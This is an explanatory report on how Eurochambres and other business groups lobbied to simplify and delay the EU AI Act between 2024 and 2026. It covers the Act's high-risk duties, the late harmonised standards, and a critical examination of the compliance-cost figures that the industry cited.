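# Eurochambres and the campaign to simplify and delay the EU AI Act, 2024–2025

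## What is Eurochambres, and what did the AI Act require of small firms?

Eurochambres is the European association of chambers of commerce and industry, and it lobbies the EU institutions on behalf of business. It dates from 1958, when the new European Economic Community gave national chambers a reason to organise in Brussels. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were due to apply in stages up to August 2027. In November 2025, before the heaviest duties applied, the European Commission proposed to lighten some and postpone others. An amending regulation took effect in July 2026. Eurochambres was one of many business organisations that wanted simpler EU rules in this period, and its case centred on small firms.

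### A network of chambers

The members of Eurochambres are associations. RCCI's *EUROCHAMBRES*, a Bulgarian chamber's page, lists 45 of them, 43 national and two transnational. The network also includes 1,700 regional and local chambers in over 40 countries, according to Eurochambres (2024), so it extends well beyond the EU's 27 member states. In a press release of 11 November 2025, Eurochambres (2025) put the number of businesses in the network at over 20 million and their employees at over 120 million. Around 93% of the businesses are small or medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* summarises the EU definition of an SME as a firm with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million.

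These figures measure the reach of the network, not how many firms hold a given view. In some countries, including Germany and Austria, the law requires businesses to belong to a chamber, so membership does not show a firm's position on AI regulation. Eurochambres collects opinions through its economic survey, which for 2026 drew answers from 41,090 businesses in 28 countries, and through the European Parliament of Enterprises. There, entrepreneurs take the seats of the real members for a day and vote on economic policy, as DIHK's *European Parliament of Enterprises* explains.

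The association's president is Vladimír Dlouhý, a Czech economist with a background in politics. Malta Chamber (2023) reported that Dlouhý, then head of the Czech Chamber of Commerce, took over in March 2023 after Luc Frieden left to lead a party into Luxembourg's general election. Commenting on the 2026 survey, Dlouhý called for "fewer and simpler regulations" and lower labour and energy costs. His complaint was about EU rules in general, and the press release does not mention the AI Act.

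Three other Brussels organisations work on similar questions and are easily confused with Eurochambres. BusinessEurope brings together national industry and employers' federations, such as Germany's BDI and France's MEDEF. SMEunited represents only small firms, from over 30 countries according to Euractiv journalist Moller-Nielsen (2024). The European DIGITAL SME Alliance represents small technology companies, which are more likely than most to build AI systems rather than only buy them. Chambers of commerce, by contrast, include firms of every size and trade.

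These groups also did not all want the same thing. Niestadt's briefing for the European Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), reports that SMEunited wanted the Act's dates tied to the arrival of technical standards and official guidance. The DIGITAL SME Alliance answered that simplification alone would not reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology, and asked for a European preference in public procurement. A request from one of these groups is therefore not evidence of what Eurochambres wanted.

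### What the Act required

The AI Act imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels of risk. The Act as passed in 2024 prohibited eight practices at the highest level, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Firms may put high-risk systems, the next level, on the market only if the systems meet a long list of requirements. The third level is subject to lighter transparency duties. Nathalie Smuha's *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly introduction to the Act, gives the examples of chatbots, which may deceive people, and synthetic images or text, which must be marked as artificially generated. All other uses are classed as minimal risk. A separate chapter covers general-purpose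 AI models, the large models on which other companies build products.

According to the Commission, most AI systems pose limited or no risk. The Act required little of a shop that used a spam filter and a stock-forecasting tool, and the argument about burdens on small firms is mainly about the high-risk level.

A system can become high-risk through a product or through its use. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two conditions for the product route, and both must hold. The AI must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I of the AI Act. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it before sale. Annex I has two sections, and the difference between them matters for the later lobbying. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under Section A laws, such as machinery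 and medical devices, alongside the product law. In areas covered by Section B, such as civil aviation and motor vehicles, the duties come in through the sector's own rules.

The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates a person's credit. Systems on the list are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. The provider makes that judgement itself, documents it and registers the system. A program that files incoming applications by job opening could plausibly qualify for the exemption, but one that ranks the applicants almost certainly could not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Article 6 gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with worked examples.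 Even if everything had gone to plan, a firm with a borderline product would have had only six months between the guidance and the start of its duties.

A firm's duties depend on its role. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. For a high-risk system, it must manage risks, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system, a conformity assessment before sale and a plan for monitoring the product afterwards. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. It has lighter duties, which include following the provider's instructions, putting competent people in charge of oversight and keeping the logs. Smuha notes that public authorities, and firms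 that use high-risk systems to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start.

A software company with twenty employees that sold a tool for ranking job applicants would have all the duties of a provider, because the Act contains no exemption for firms of its size. A hotel that bought the tool would have only the duties of a deployer. The chambers' members come from every trade, so most of those affected by the high-risk rules at all would probably have been deployers. Any firm that provided or used AI, high-risk or not, also had to ensure that its staff understood it well enough, a duty the Act calls AI literacy.

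The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the original dates:

| Date | What was to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; deadline for member states to name authorities and set penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties for Annex III systems; transparency duties; start of enforcement; at least one regulatory sandbox in each member state |
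| 2 August 2027 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I) |

### How a standard shows compliance

Much of the high-risk chapter is worded generally. For example, a system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no number. EU product law usually works this way. According to the European Ombudsman, legislators since 1985 have set only essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards.

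The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards describes the procedure, which starts with a request from the Commission to the European standardisation organisations. Two of them, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee in June 2021 that drafts the standards for the AI Act. Its members are experts from industry, academia and civil society. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. Once a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

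Once a standard is cited in this way, a system that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the law treats the system as meeting the requirements unless an authority proves otherwise. Under *Article 40*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the requirement in question.

Firms may comply without a standard, but each must then work out for itself what "appropriate" means and be ready to defend its answer. A large manufacturer has lawyers and engineers for that, but a twenty-person software company may have neither to spare, so standards matter more to small providers than their voluntary status suggests. The existing international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, was not a ready substitute. Its aims do not match those of the quality management system in the Act, so the Commission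 asked for a new standard. The Act also lets the Commission adopt its own common specifications as a fallback. The first harmonised standards were not expected before 2026, the year the Annex III duties were to start, and their lateness became the main argument for delay.

### Relief for small firms in the original text

The AI Act includes support for small companies. The European Commission's *Article 62* page lists what member states must provide: training suited to these companies' needs, channels for advice, help to take part in standard-setting, and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes for testing an AI system before sale. Fees for conformity assessment must be proportionate to a firm's size. The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act, must supply templates and a single information platform. SMEs may also submit their technical documentation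 in simplified form.

Most of this help depended on others delivering it on time. Member states had until 2 August 2026 to open a sandbox, the same day the Annex III duties were to begin, so a small provider could not count on testing its product under supervision before it had to comply.

The relief on fines for SMEs needed no such preparation. Article 99, as reproduced by the Dresden data protection consultancy DATUREX, sets three ceilings: €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. The limit for an SME is the lower of the two figures, while for other companies it is the higher.

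An SME with a turnover of €10 million that neglects its duties for high-risk AI systems risks a fine of at most €300,000. At €50 million, the top of the SME turnover range, the maximum is €1.5 million. A company with 300 staff and a turnover of €60 million is no longer an SME, so its maximum is €15 million, although 3% of its turnover would be only €1.8 million. Actual fines may be lower, but the tenfold jump at the threshold helps to explain why the Commission later wanted to extend some SME relief to "small mid-caps", firms somewhat above the SME limits.

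### The turn to simplification

The political climate changed almost as soon as the AI Act became law. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had asked Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, to report on Europe's competitiveness. His report, *The future of European competitiveness*, appeared on 9 September 2024, less than six weeks after the Act entered into force. Draghi (2024) attributed the gap in output between the EU and the United States mainly to slower productivity growth in the EU, and noted that real disposable income per head had grown almost twice as much in the US as in the EU since 2000.

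Regulation was one part of the Draghi report's diagnosis. In extracts reproduced in Collison's *Draghi on Europe*, Draghi counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and over 270 regulators active in digital networks, and objected that many of the laws dictate business practices in advance to avert possible harms. Lawfare cites the report's finding that more than half of Europe's SMEs name regulatory obstacles and administrative burden as their greatest challenge. That finding covers regulation of every kind, and it could hardly reflect experience of the AI Act, because none of the Act's duties applied yet.

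Draghi was more measured about the AI Act in his report than in speech. According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, the report praised the ambitions behind the Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, but warned that their complexity and overlaps could hold back European AI. It proposed simplifying the rules and removing the overlaps rather than repealing them. But ANSA's *AI opens window of opportunities for EU* (2024) quotes Draghi as saying of the same legislation that "we are self-destructing, we are killing our companies". Moller-Nielsen wrote that business groups welcomed the report on the day it came out, while Europe's largest trade union confederation criticised it.

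The Commission had promised to cut the burden of reporting by 25% in March 2023, before Draghi's report. The European Commission's *A simpler and faster Europe*, a policy paper of 11 February 2025, kept the 25% target, with 35% for SMEs, but applied it to all recurring administrative costs, a much larger base than reporting alone. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, put those costs at about €150 billion in 2022, so a 25% cut means €37.5 billion a year by the end of the Commission's term in 2029. The paper gives no equivalent sum for SMEs. Draghi had wanted a 50% cut for them, according to Bocconi University's *Regulatory maze*. The Commission also required that the savings not undermine the aims of the laws in question.

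Its chief instrument was the omnibus, which the European Commission defines as a package of proposals that amends several existing EU laws at once, usually in one policy area. The Commission presented twelve such packages between January 2025 and June 2026. The first, on sustainability rules, came out on 26 February 2025 and included a short directive whose only purpose was to postpone certain reporting and due diligence duties for companies. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted that directive within seven weeks. In Brussels, a law that postpones duties without changing them is known as a "stop the clock" law. The directive gave those who wanted more time under the AI Act a recent precedent.

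In February 2025 the AI Act was not yet an obvious candidate for the same treatment. The policy paper's entry for a digital package covered cybersecurity and data rules and promised a wider assessment of whether EU digital law suited smaller businesses, but it did not name the Act. On 19 November the Commission presented its seventh omnibus, which included a separate proposal to amend the AI Act.

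## What did Eurochambres ask for, and when?

The earliest known document in which Eurochambres clearly asked to postpone the AI Act is a joint statement of 12 March 2026, nearly four months after the Commission proposed a delay. Eurochambres had wanted lighter EU rules for years, but its known publications from 2024 and 2025 mostly concerned simplification in general or other laws.

### Sixty proposals, none on the AI Act

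Eurochambres' list of the most burdensome EU laws is dated 2 December 2024, four months after the AI Act entered into force. The Slovenian chamber of commerce sent the full text to two government ministers ten days later (GZS, 2024). It counted 51 measures on existing laws and six on pending bills, while Eurochambres spoke of 60 proposals. According to the Bulgarian chamber's page *Eurochambres input on most burdensome proposals for regulatory reduction* (BCCI), the Eurochambres board discussed the proposals on 10 December with Jörgen Warborn, a Swedish member of the European Parliament and president of SME Europe.

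The list fills about 40 pages and ranges from customs codes to allergen labels. Some of it concerns digital law. Eurochambres wanted companies to report a data breach under the GDPR only when it posed a high risk to people, and the 72-hour deadline to stop running at weekends. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, a serious incident can require up to five reports, and Eurochambres proposed two instead. The AI Act does not appear in the list, and artificial intelligence comes up only once, as a tool that authorities could use to issue social security certificates for employees who travel abroad.

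The AI Act's absence from the list does not prove that the chambers were happy with it, because Eurochambres described the list as incomplete and unranked. The Act's newness is a poor explanation for the omission, since the list includes laws not yet published in the EU's Official Journal and bills that Parliament and the Council had yet to adopt. Most likely, customs, packaging and sustainability rules troubled the members more in late 2024.

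Two entries were indirectly relevant to the AI Act. Eurochambres wanted simpler requirements for medical devices and an early evaluation of the regulation that governs them. That regulation is one of the Section A laws, so a company selling AI-assisted diagnostic equipment would have to comply with both it and the AI Act, but Eurochambres did not raise the overlap. It also wanted to lift the staff limit for SMEs from 250 to at least 500 or, failing that, to create a category for mid-sized companies. Its stated reason was access to public funding, but a wider definition would also have brought more firms under the AI Act's relief for SMEs. In November 2025 the Commission proposed similar relief for small mid-caps.

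At this point, Eurochambres was already asking the EU to delay other laws, but not the AI Act. It wanted the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive postponed so that large companies could prepare. It also wanted the EU to urgently suspend the deforestation regulation, which bars goods such as cocoa and timber from the EU market if their production destroyed forest. The Commission had proposed that suspension two months earlier.

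### General appeals in 2025

On 21 March 2025 Dlouhý wrote to Stéphane Séjourné, an executive vice-president of the Commission, to protest that it had dropped plans to appoint an SME envoy. Agence Europe's *Eurochambres and SMEunited regret failure to appoint an EU SME Envoy* quotes the letter's call for a "fully dedicated internal Commission advocate for SMEs". Dlouhý saw the post as a safeguard against future rules that would be too burdensome for small firms.

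On 29 September, the association published a scoreboard of the Commission's progress on its 60 proposals. BCCI's *Eurochambres scoreboard* reports that the association judged only 13% of them, or about eight, to have been addressed. This is Eurochambres' own assessment, and it does not cover the AI Act, which was not among the 60. The low score explains some of the chambers' impatience, since the Commission had already presented several omnibus packages by then.

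A Eurochambres position paper of 20 October dealt with the single market. Its most concrete proposal, described by Marchal in *Eurochambres calls for ambitious ‘roadmap’ for single market*, was a "table of obligations" in every new law that would set out whom the law covers and how to comply. Software could then compare the tables to find overlaps between laws. The proposal concerned future legislation, and Marchal mentions no request about the AI Act.

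In a poll at the European Parliament of Enterprises on 4 November, 93% of companies reported no fall in administrative burdens over the past year, according to DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers. The results of Eurochambres' economic survey came out a week later. Respondents across Europe ranked labour costs as their biggest challenge for 2026 and regulation second, according to BCCI's *Results of the European Economic Survey on the companies business expectations*. Eurochambres argued from these results that the EU should minimise rules for SMEs and provide digital infrastructure to help them comply. The survey ranked regulation as a whole, so it doesn't show how many firms were worried about the AI Act in particular.

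### Silence on the Digital Omnibus

Meanwhile, the Commission held a call for evidence on its planned Digital Omnibus from 16 September to 14 October 2025. The call covered rules on data, AI and cybersecurity (Euronews, 2025). According to Niestadt's summary of the replies, several business representatives wanted later dates for the high-risk rules, while SMEs asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

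No reply from Eurochambres has been found, nor has any statement from it on the proposal of 19 November. One may exist, since the association counted more than 60 policy positions for 2025 in its year-end review. Other business groups welcomed the proposal at once, BusinessEurope on 19 November and SMEunited on 20 November. Eurochambres's illustrated Bluesky posts from 24 November to 23 December cover housing, trade with South America, climate targets and many other topics, but not the Digital Omnibus. Several of them call for or welcome a postponement of the deforestation regulation.

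One post concerns the AI Act. The European Parliament was preparing a report on AI at work, which it could use to ask the Commission to propose a new law. On 12 December, Eurochambres (2025) argued that the report should not call for extra legislation because the AI Act, the GDPR and labour law "already apply", and that the EU should concentrate on enforcing existing rules.

For the AI Act this was only partly true. The ban on emotion recognition at work and the AI literacy duty were in force, but the duties for high-risk systems used in hiring and managing staff were not due until August 2026. Three weeks before the post, the Commission had proposed delaying those duties to as late as December 2027, and three months after it, Eurochambres itself asked for a delay. A business association can consistently want both fewer laws and later dates, but its argument that existing law is enough is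 weaker while the most relevant part of that law does not yet apply.

### The joint statement of March 2026

On 12 March 2026 Eurochambres and 47 other organisations sent the members of Parliament and the Council a letter, published as DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026). DIGITALEUROPE is a Brussels association for the digital industry. Most signatories represent technology companies or manufacturers, among them the German digital association Bitkom, the car makers' association ACEA and MedTech Europe. The Slovenian and Croatian chambers signed in their own names. Eurochambres may not have drafted the letter, but it endorsed the requests by signing it and publishing it on its own website. Niestadt's briefing links to that copy.

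The letter's main complaint was double regulation. A manufacturer that built an AI safety function into a machine would have to satisfy both the machinery rules and the AI Act, and the signatories feared that overlapping or conflicting assessments would slow certification. They asked legislators to move sectors with their own product safety laws from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which would leave the AI requirements for these products to each sector's own rules and authorities.

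The AI Act already dealt with part of this problem. Article 8 lets providers of Section A products include the Act's testing and documentation in procedures they already follow, and under Article 43 a single conformity assessment can cover both sets of requirements. The case for the move is therefore stronger where two laws have incompatible requirements than where they duplicate each other, but the letter gives no example of an outright conflict.

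The move also leaves a gap until the sector's rules include AI requirements. In May 2026 the legislators made the change for machinery. The Commission has until August 2028 to write the AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation (Ståhl and Romani, 2026, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*). Parliament had wanted to move the whole of Section A. Another group of associations endorsed that position on 10 April in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which Eurochambres did not sign.

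The signatories' other large request was to postpone the Act's upcoming deadlines through a "targeted, standalone proposal" that Parliament and the Council would adopt quickly. Only the Commission can propose EU legislation of this kind, so they asked the two institutions to request a proposal from it. They named no new dates and did not limit the request to high-risk systems. Read literally, it covered both the transparency duties and the duties for Annex III systems, which were due on the same day, 2 August 2026.

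The signatories also made two smaller requests in the letter. They wanted Parliament and the Council to align the timelines for the AI proposal and its sister proposal on data and cybersecurity more closely, and they wanted clearer rules on using personal data to develop AI. They cited estimates that initial compliance could cost an SME up to €600,000. But their examples of double regulation came from machinery, medical technology and radio equipment, and a hotel or shop that merely used AI would gain nothing from a move to Section B.

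### The sustainability precedent

The Commission had already proposed a delay by then, so the signatories wanted to separate it from the rest of the omnibus. If negotiations over the more contested changes ran past 2 August 2026, the original duties would take effect as scheduled. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) had made the same request alone on 16 February, but only for the high-risk requirements, and argued that the combined proposal forced legislators "to choose urgency over quality".

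The model was the "stop the clock" directive on sustainability, which the Commission proposed in February 2025 to postpone companies' deadlines, separately from its proposal to change their duties. The Council agreed its position on the new dates on 26 March. On 1 April Parliament agreed to use its urgent procedure, which let the bill skip the committee stage, and it approved the text on 3 April, 36 days after the Commission's proposal. Parliament approved the final agreement on the changes to the duties on 16 December, more than eight months after companies knew their new deadlines. Eurochambres applauded the December vote on Bluesky.

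Eurochambres had particular reason to like this example because it had asked in December 2024 for the reporting directive to be postponed. But the comparison with the AI Act is looser than the letter suggests. In 2025 the Commission had separated the delay from the other changes from the start. To do the same in March 2026, it would have had to draft a new bill when the Council was one day from adopting its negotiating position on the full package and Parliament's lead committees were six days from their vote.

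A separate bill would also have gained little time. If the Commission had proposed it at the end of March and the legislators had kept to the pace of 2025, Parliament would have approved it in early May. EUbusiness reports that negotiators agreed on the whole omnibus that same month, moving the high-risk duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Digital Fitness Check*, a paper from the German industry federation BDI, had called a timely decision through the ordinary procedure "unrealistic", but the amending regulation took effect in July, weeks before the original deadline. The separate bill would have been useful mainly as insurance in case the omnibus talks failed.

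### Who asked first, and who asked for more

Others had been calling for a delay for about a year when Eurochambres signed. *Making digital regulation work*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site that was online by 25 March 2025, called for at least 12 more months. It argued that companies would have too little time to apply the technical standards before August 2026. The standardisation bodies were considering about 35 of them, most of which would be ready only at the end of 2025 or in early 2026, and a company needs six to twelve months to put even one into practice.

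Governments took up the idea by June. Poland, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council, planned to formally propose a "stop-the-clock" mechanism at a meeting of telecommunications ministers on 6 June, according to Helzer and Torres (2025) of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The U.S. Chamber, a lobby group, strongly supported the plan but does not represent the European chambers.

Later that month CCIA Europe (2025), which represents computer and communications companies, urged heads of state and government to back a "bold" pause. On 27 June the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic asked, in *Urgent Concerns* (2025), for parts of the Act to be postponed until standards and compliance tools were ready. It also complained that the draft standards were too prescriptive and diverged from international ones, problems that a delay alone would not fix. Dlouhý, the Eurochambres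 president, once led a different body, the Czech Chamber of Commerce, so the confederation's letter is not evidence of his views.

The chief executives of nearly 50 large European companies made the most far-reaching demand on 3 July. They wanted a two-year "clock-stop" for the high-risk duties and for the duties on general-purpose AI models, which were due to begin a month later. In their letter, quoted by Out-Law News, they said the time should allow "for further simplification of the new rules". Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission was not then willing to grant a general grace period. Civil society groups urged it to keep to that position in the 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), dated 9 July.

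In September Draghi also called for a pause in the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were better understood, going beyond the simplification he had recommended a year earlier. Two months later the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties by up to 16 months for Annex III systems and up to 12 for Annex I. The general-purpose rules had started on schedule in August, so the chief executives got less than they had asked for on both sets of rules. BDI still wanted the high-risk duties delayed by 24 months.

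The large associations closest to Eurochambres differed in how firmly they committed to a delay. On 17 July 2025, BusinessEurope published a long paper that reviewed digital law one regulation at a time, according to Agence Europe's *BusinessEurope concerned about consequences of fragmentation of Europe’s digital regulatory framework*. Markus Beyrer, BusinessEurope's director general, said in its *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025) that the Commission had met "legitimate and long-standing demands" from business owners.

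SMEunited was more specific, with its president, Petri Salminen, praising the Commission for the delay itself in EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025). SMEunited wanted a pause tied to the arrival of standards and guidance, so its length would not be fixed. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter*, from small technology companies, called for at least six months after they arrived.

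DIHK, the German member of Eurochambres, was more cautious. While the Commission was still planning the package, DIHK backed it in a paper that asked for practical guidelines and "realistic timelines", a phrase that could include a postponement but does not mention one. Eurochambres went further in the joint statement of March 2026, which called for a delay but did not say how long it should last. DIHK, BusinessEurope and SMEunited did not sign that statement.

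## Does the argument about small firms hold up?

The argument is strongest for a small company that builds high-risk AI and has little experience of product regulation. The standards such a company needed were late. The cost figures in the joint statement that Eurochambres signed are weaker evidence, because the largest seem to be based on a company starting from nothing and the figures don't show how much a delay would save.

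Small technology companies made the argument most fully, in the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Help Europe Lead in AI*, an open letter to the Commission's leadership. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. The AI Act words the duties for high-risk systems in general terms.
2. Harmonised standards turn those terms into specific instructions.
3. The standards will not be ready when the duties start.
4. A large company can pay lawyers and compliance staff to manage without standards, but a small one cannot.
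5. The duties should therefore wait.

The alliance wanted them to wait until August 2027, or until six months after all the relevant standards, sandboxes and guidance were working if that was later. The joint statement of March 2026 does not mention the late standards, so the cost figures matter more to Eurochambres' case than to the alliance's.

### How late were the standards?

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, expected it to extend the deadline to August. In October Toffaletti (2025), the alliance's secretary general, reported in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* that only 15 of 45 planned standards were out and that the Commission had published none.

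Even that count overstates progress. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a standard published in July 2026 as the first in support of the Act, so the earlier 15 were probably background documents. Kilian and colleagues list one such document, a technical report on the robustness of neural networks, as finished.

In the same month as Toffaletti's count, the two standards bodies adopted emergency measures, set out in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts was to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and drafts could skip the usual final vote. The bodies aimed to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

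So far they have done this only in part. The July standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system, which is the set of internal procedures a provider uses to control how it designs, tests and documents its AI. It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The risk management standard was still a draft, and DIN (2026), the German standards body, took public comments on it until 11 November. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité also lists the standards on logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as under development.

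The business groups' forecast was correct. On 2 August 2026, the original start date for Annex III systems, a provider would have had one relevant standard, which was only weeks old and did not yet give a presumption of conformity.

Other support was late too. Toffaletti reported that by May 2025 only Spain had a sandbox ready, and it was not fully tested. Ten member states had not proposed the legislation needed to create one. By October only eight of the 27 had clearly designated their market surveillance authorities, which check products on the market, although the deadline had passed in August. A company can comply without a sandbox, but it needs an authority to get an official answer. EU legislators accepted in the amending law, *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), that such delays had made the burden "heavier than expected".

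### Do small firms suffer more?

The evidence comes mainly from interviews. Kilian and colleagues spoke to 23 organisations with between 5 and 4,000 staff. Most thought the August 2026 deadline was impractical and estimated that a company typically needs 12 months to apply a single standard, even with outside help. Without standards, a provider must pay for legal and technical opinions.

*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) reports similar worries from 15 interviews and a workshop for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the medical software company Tiplu, did not know what to prepare immediately and what to postpone in favour of innovation. A small legal technology company complained of extra rounds of compliance and legal review during development.

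Experience mattered as well as size. Some companies that already worked under medical device rules told Kilian and colleagues that they could meet the deadline, though smaller medical firms still lacked staff. Maria Zerhusen of Empion, a recruitment technology company, told Hacker and colleagues that her company had started its risk analyses early and that the requirements were "by no means unfeasible".

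Neither study shows how common these problems are, because the interviewees were not a random sample. Both studies also have ties to industry. Kilian, who worked on both, runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems. He also sits on the board of the German AI Association, which supported the Bertelsmann study. That study's interviewees included the DIGITAL SME Alliance. These groups' interests are not all aligned, since a testing company can profit from strict rules that other AI companies would rather avoid.

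Small firms would still be at a disadvantage once the standards were finished. Kilian and colleagues thought they would probably need years to apply the roughly 35 standards then planned. At the usual price of €100 to €300 each, the full set would cost €3,500 to €10,500, although a 2024 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice requires free access to harmonised standards. Small firms also rarely take part in the committees that write the standards, where large companies dominate.

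### Where do the cost figures come from?

In the joint statement, published by DIGITALEUROPE, the signatories put the initial cost for an SME that develops a high-risk system at up to €319,000, plus up to €150,000 a year afterwards, and attributed both figures to the Commission. They also cited "further studies" for an initial cost of €600,000, which they equated with a 30–40% loss of profit.

A footnote cites the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) as the source of the €319,000 figure. But the figure appears to be the cost of a new quality management system, which Commission staff said the assessment had left out. They considered including that cost "misleading" because most companies that make AI already have such a system, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

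The likelier origin is the research behind the assessment. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) calculated costs from the time the new tasks would take. CEPS, the think tank that carried out the study with two consultancies, later summarised the results for a quality management system in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). A new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The €319,000 is near the top of that range, which applies in full only to a company with no such system. The €150,000 a year is about twice CEPS's maintenance cost, and the statement gives no breakdown of it.

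The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *European AI Act* reported a much lower figure from the same impact assessment. It put compliance costs at €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4% of the average €170,000 price of an AI system. For a company that met none of the requirements in its normal work, CEPS estimated 17%, or €28,900 on the same system, not counting the cost of a new quality management system.

The footnote cites Kilian and colleagues for the €600,000, but they conclude that compliance costs €100,000 to €300,000 a year. The signatories appear to have added about €100,000 for compliance staff and over €200,000 for certification to the €319,000, which makes about €619,000.

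That sum has several problems. The €100,000 is a yearly cost, so it does not belong in an initial total. If the €319,000 already includes staff time, the total counts some work twice. The €200,000 is one medical technology company's estimate, but Article 43 of the Act lets providers of most Annex III systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The interview figures are also the companies' own forecasts, made before the standards were finished.

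The claim about profits seems to be older than the €600,000 figure. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that a quality management system costing €400,000 would cut profit by 40% at an SME with a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%. For the same company, €319,000 would be 32% of profit and €600,000 would be 60%, so the range of 30–40% fits the older figures but not the €600,000 that appears beside it in the statement. CEPS had disputed the €400,000 figure in 2021, when another think tank used it, and suspected that it was the highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance.

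Only a minority of AI companies would face costs on this scale. The Commission expected 5–15% of AI systems to be high-risk. Kilian and colleagues also cite a study of 106 systems that classed at least 18% as high-risk, and an industry survey of 113 AI providers that put the figure at 33%. Since most SMEs do not develop AI, the share of all SMEs facing these costs must be much smaller. According to the Irish government's summary, the Commission concluded from its own test that the Act would not affect most SMEs.

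### What the figures mean for one company

A hypothetical software company makes a profit of €400,000 a year and sells one high-risk hiring tool. In this example, the whole €319,000 is the cost of a new quality management system, and a company that already has one must do only a quarter of the work.

| Initial cost | No quality management system | Existing system |
|---|---|---|
| Lower figure | €319,000 (80% of a year's profit) | about €80,000 (20%) |
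| Higher figure | €600,000 (150%) | about €361,000 (90%) |

The company could probably assess the tool itself and avoid the €200,000 for certification. The higher figure would then fall to €400,000 (100% of a year's profit) for a company with no system and about €161,000 (40%) for one with a system. Running costs of €150,000 would take another 37.5% of profit each year, though a company with an existing system already pays part of them.

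The one-quarter figure is only an illustration. The online bank N26 told Hacker and colleagues that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with German banking rules it already followed. A company whose system follows the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 might have more left to do. Even €80,000 is a serious expense for a company of this size, but the joint statement's figures describe the worst case.

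### Should the duties wait?

None of these estimates separates out the extra cost of complying before the standards exist, which is the part a delay could save. Kilian and colleagues asked largely about the cost of following the standards, which companies would still have to pay later. High costs are a better argument for lighter duties or subsidies than for a later start. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, objects that the amending law mostly bought time.

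The consumer organisation ANEC (2025), which helps write the standards, opposed linking the Act's dates to them. In its reply to the Commission's call for evidence, it argued that standards are voluntary and so cannot be a precondition for legal duties. It also wrote that companies could already act on the Act's principles, and that the risks to consumers outweighed the "inconvenience" of working without standards.

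ANEC is right about the law, but some duties are much harder than others to meet without a standard. One manufacturer told Kilian and colleagues that it could document how it developed its AI but did not know which methods would count as proof of the system's performance. Other companies were similarly unsure about tests for bias and robustness. These accounts would support starting the documentation duties on time and postponing the technical ones, a narrower delay than either the alliance or Eurochambres requested.

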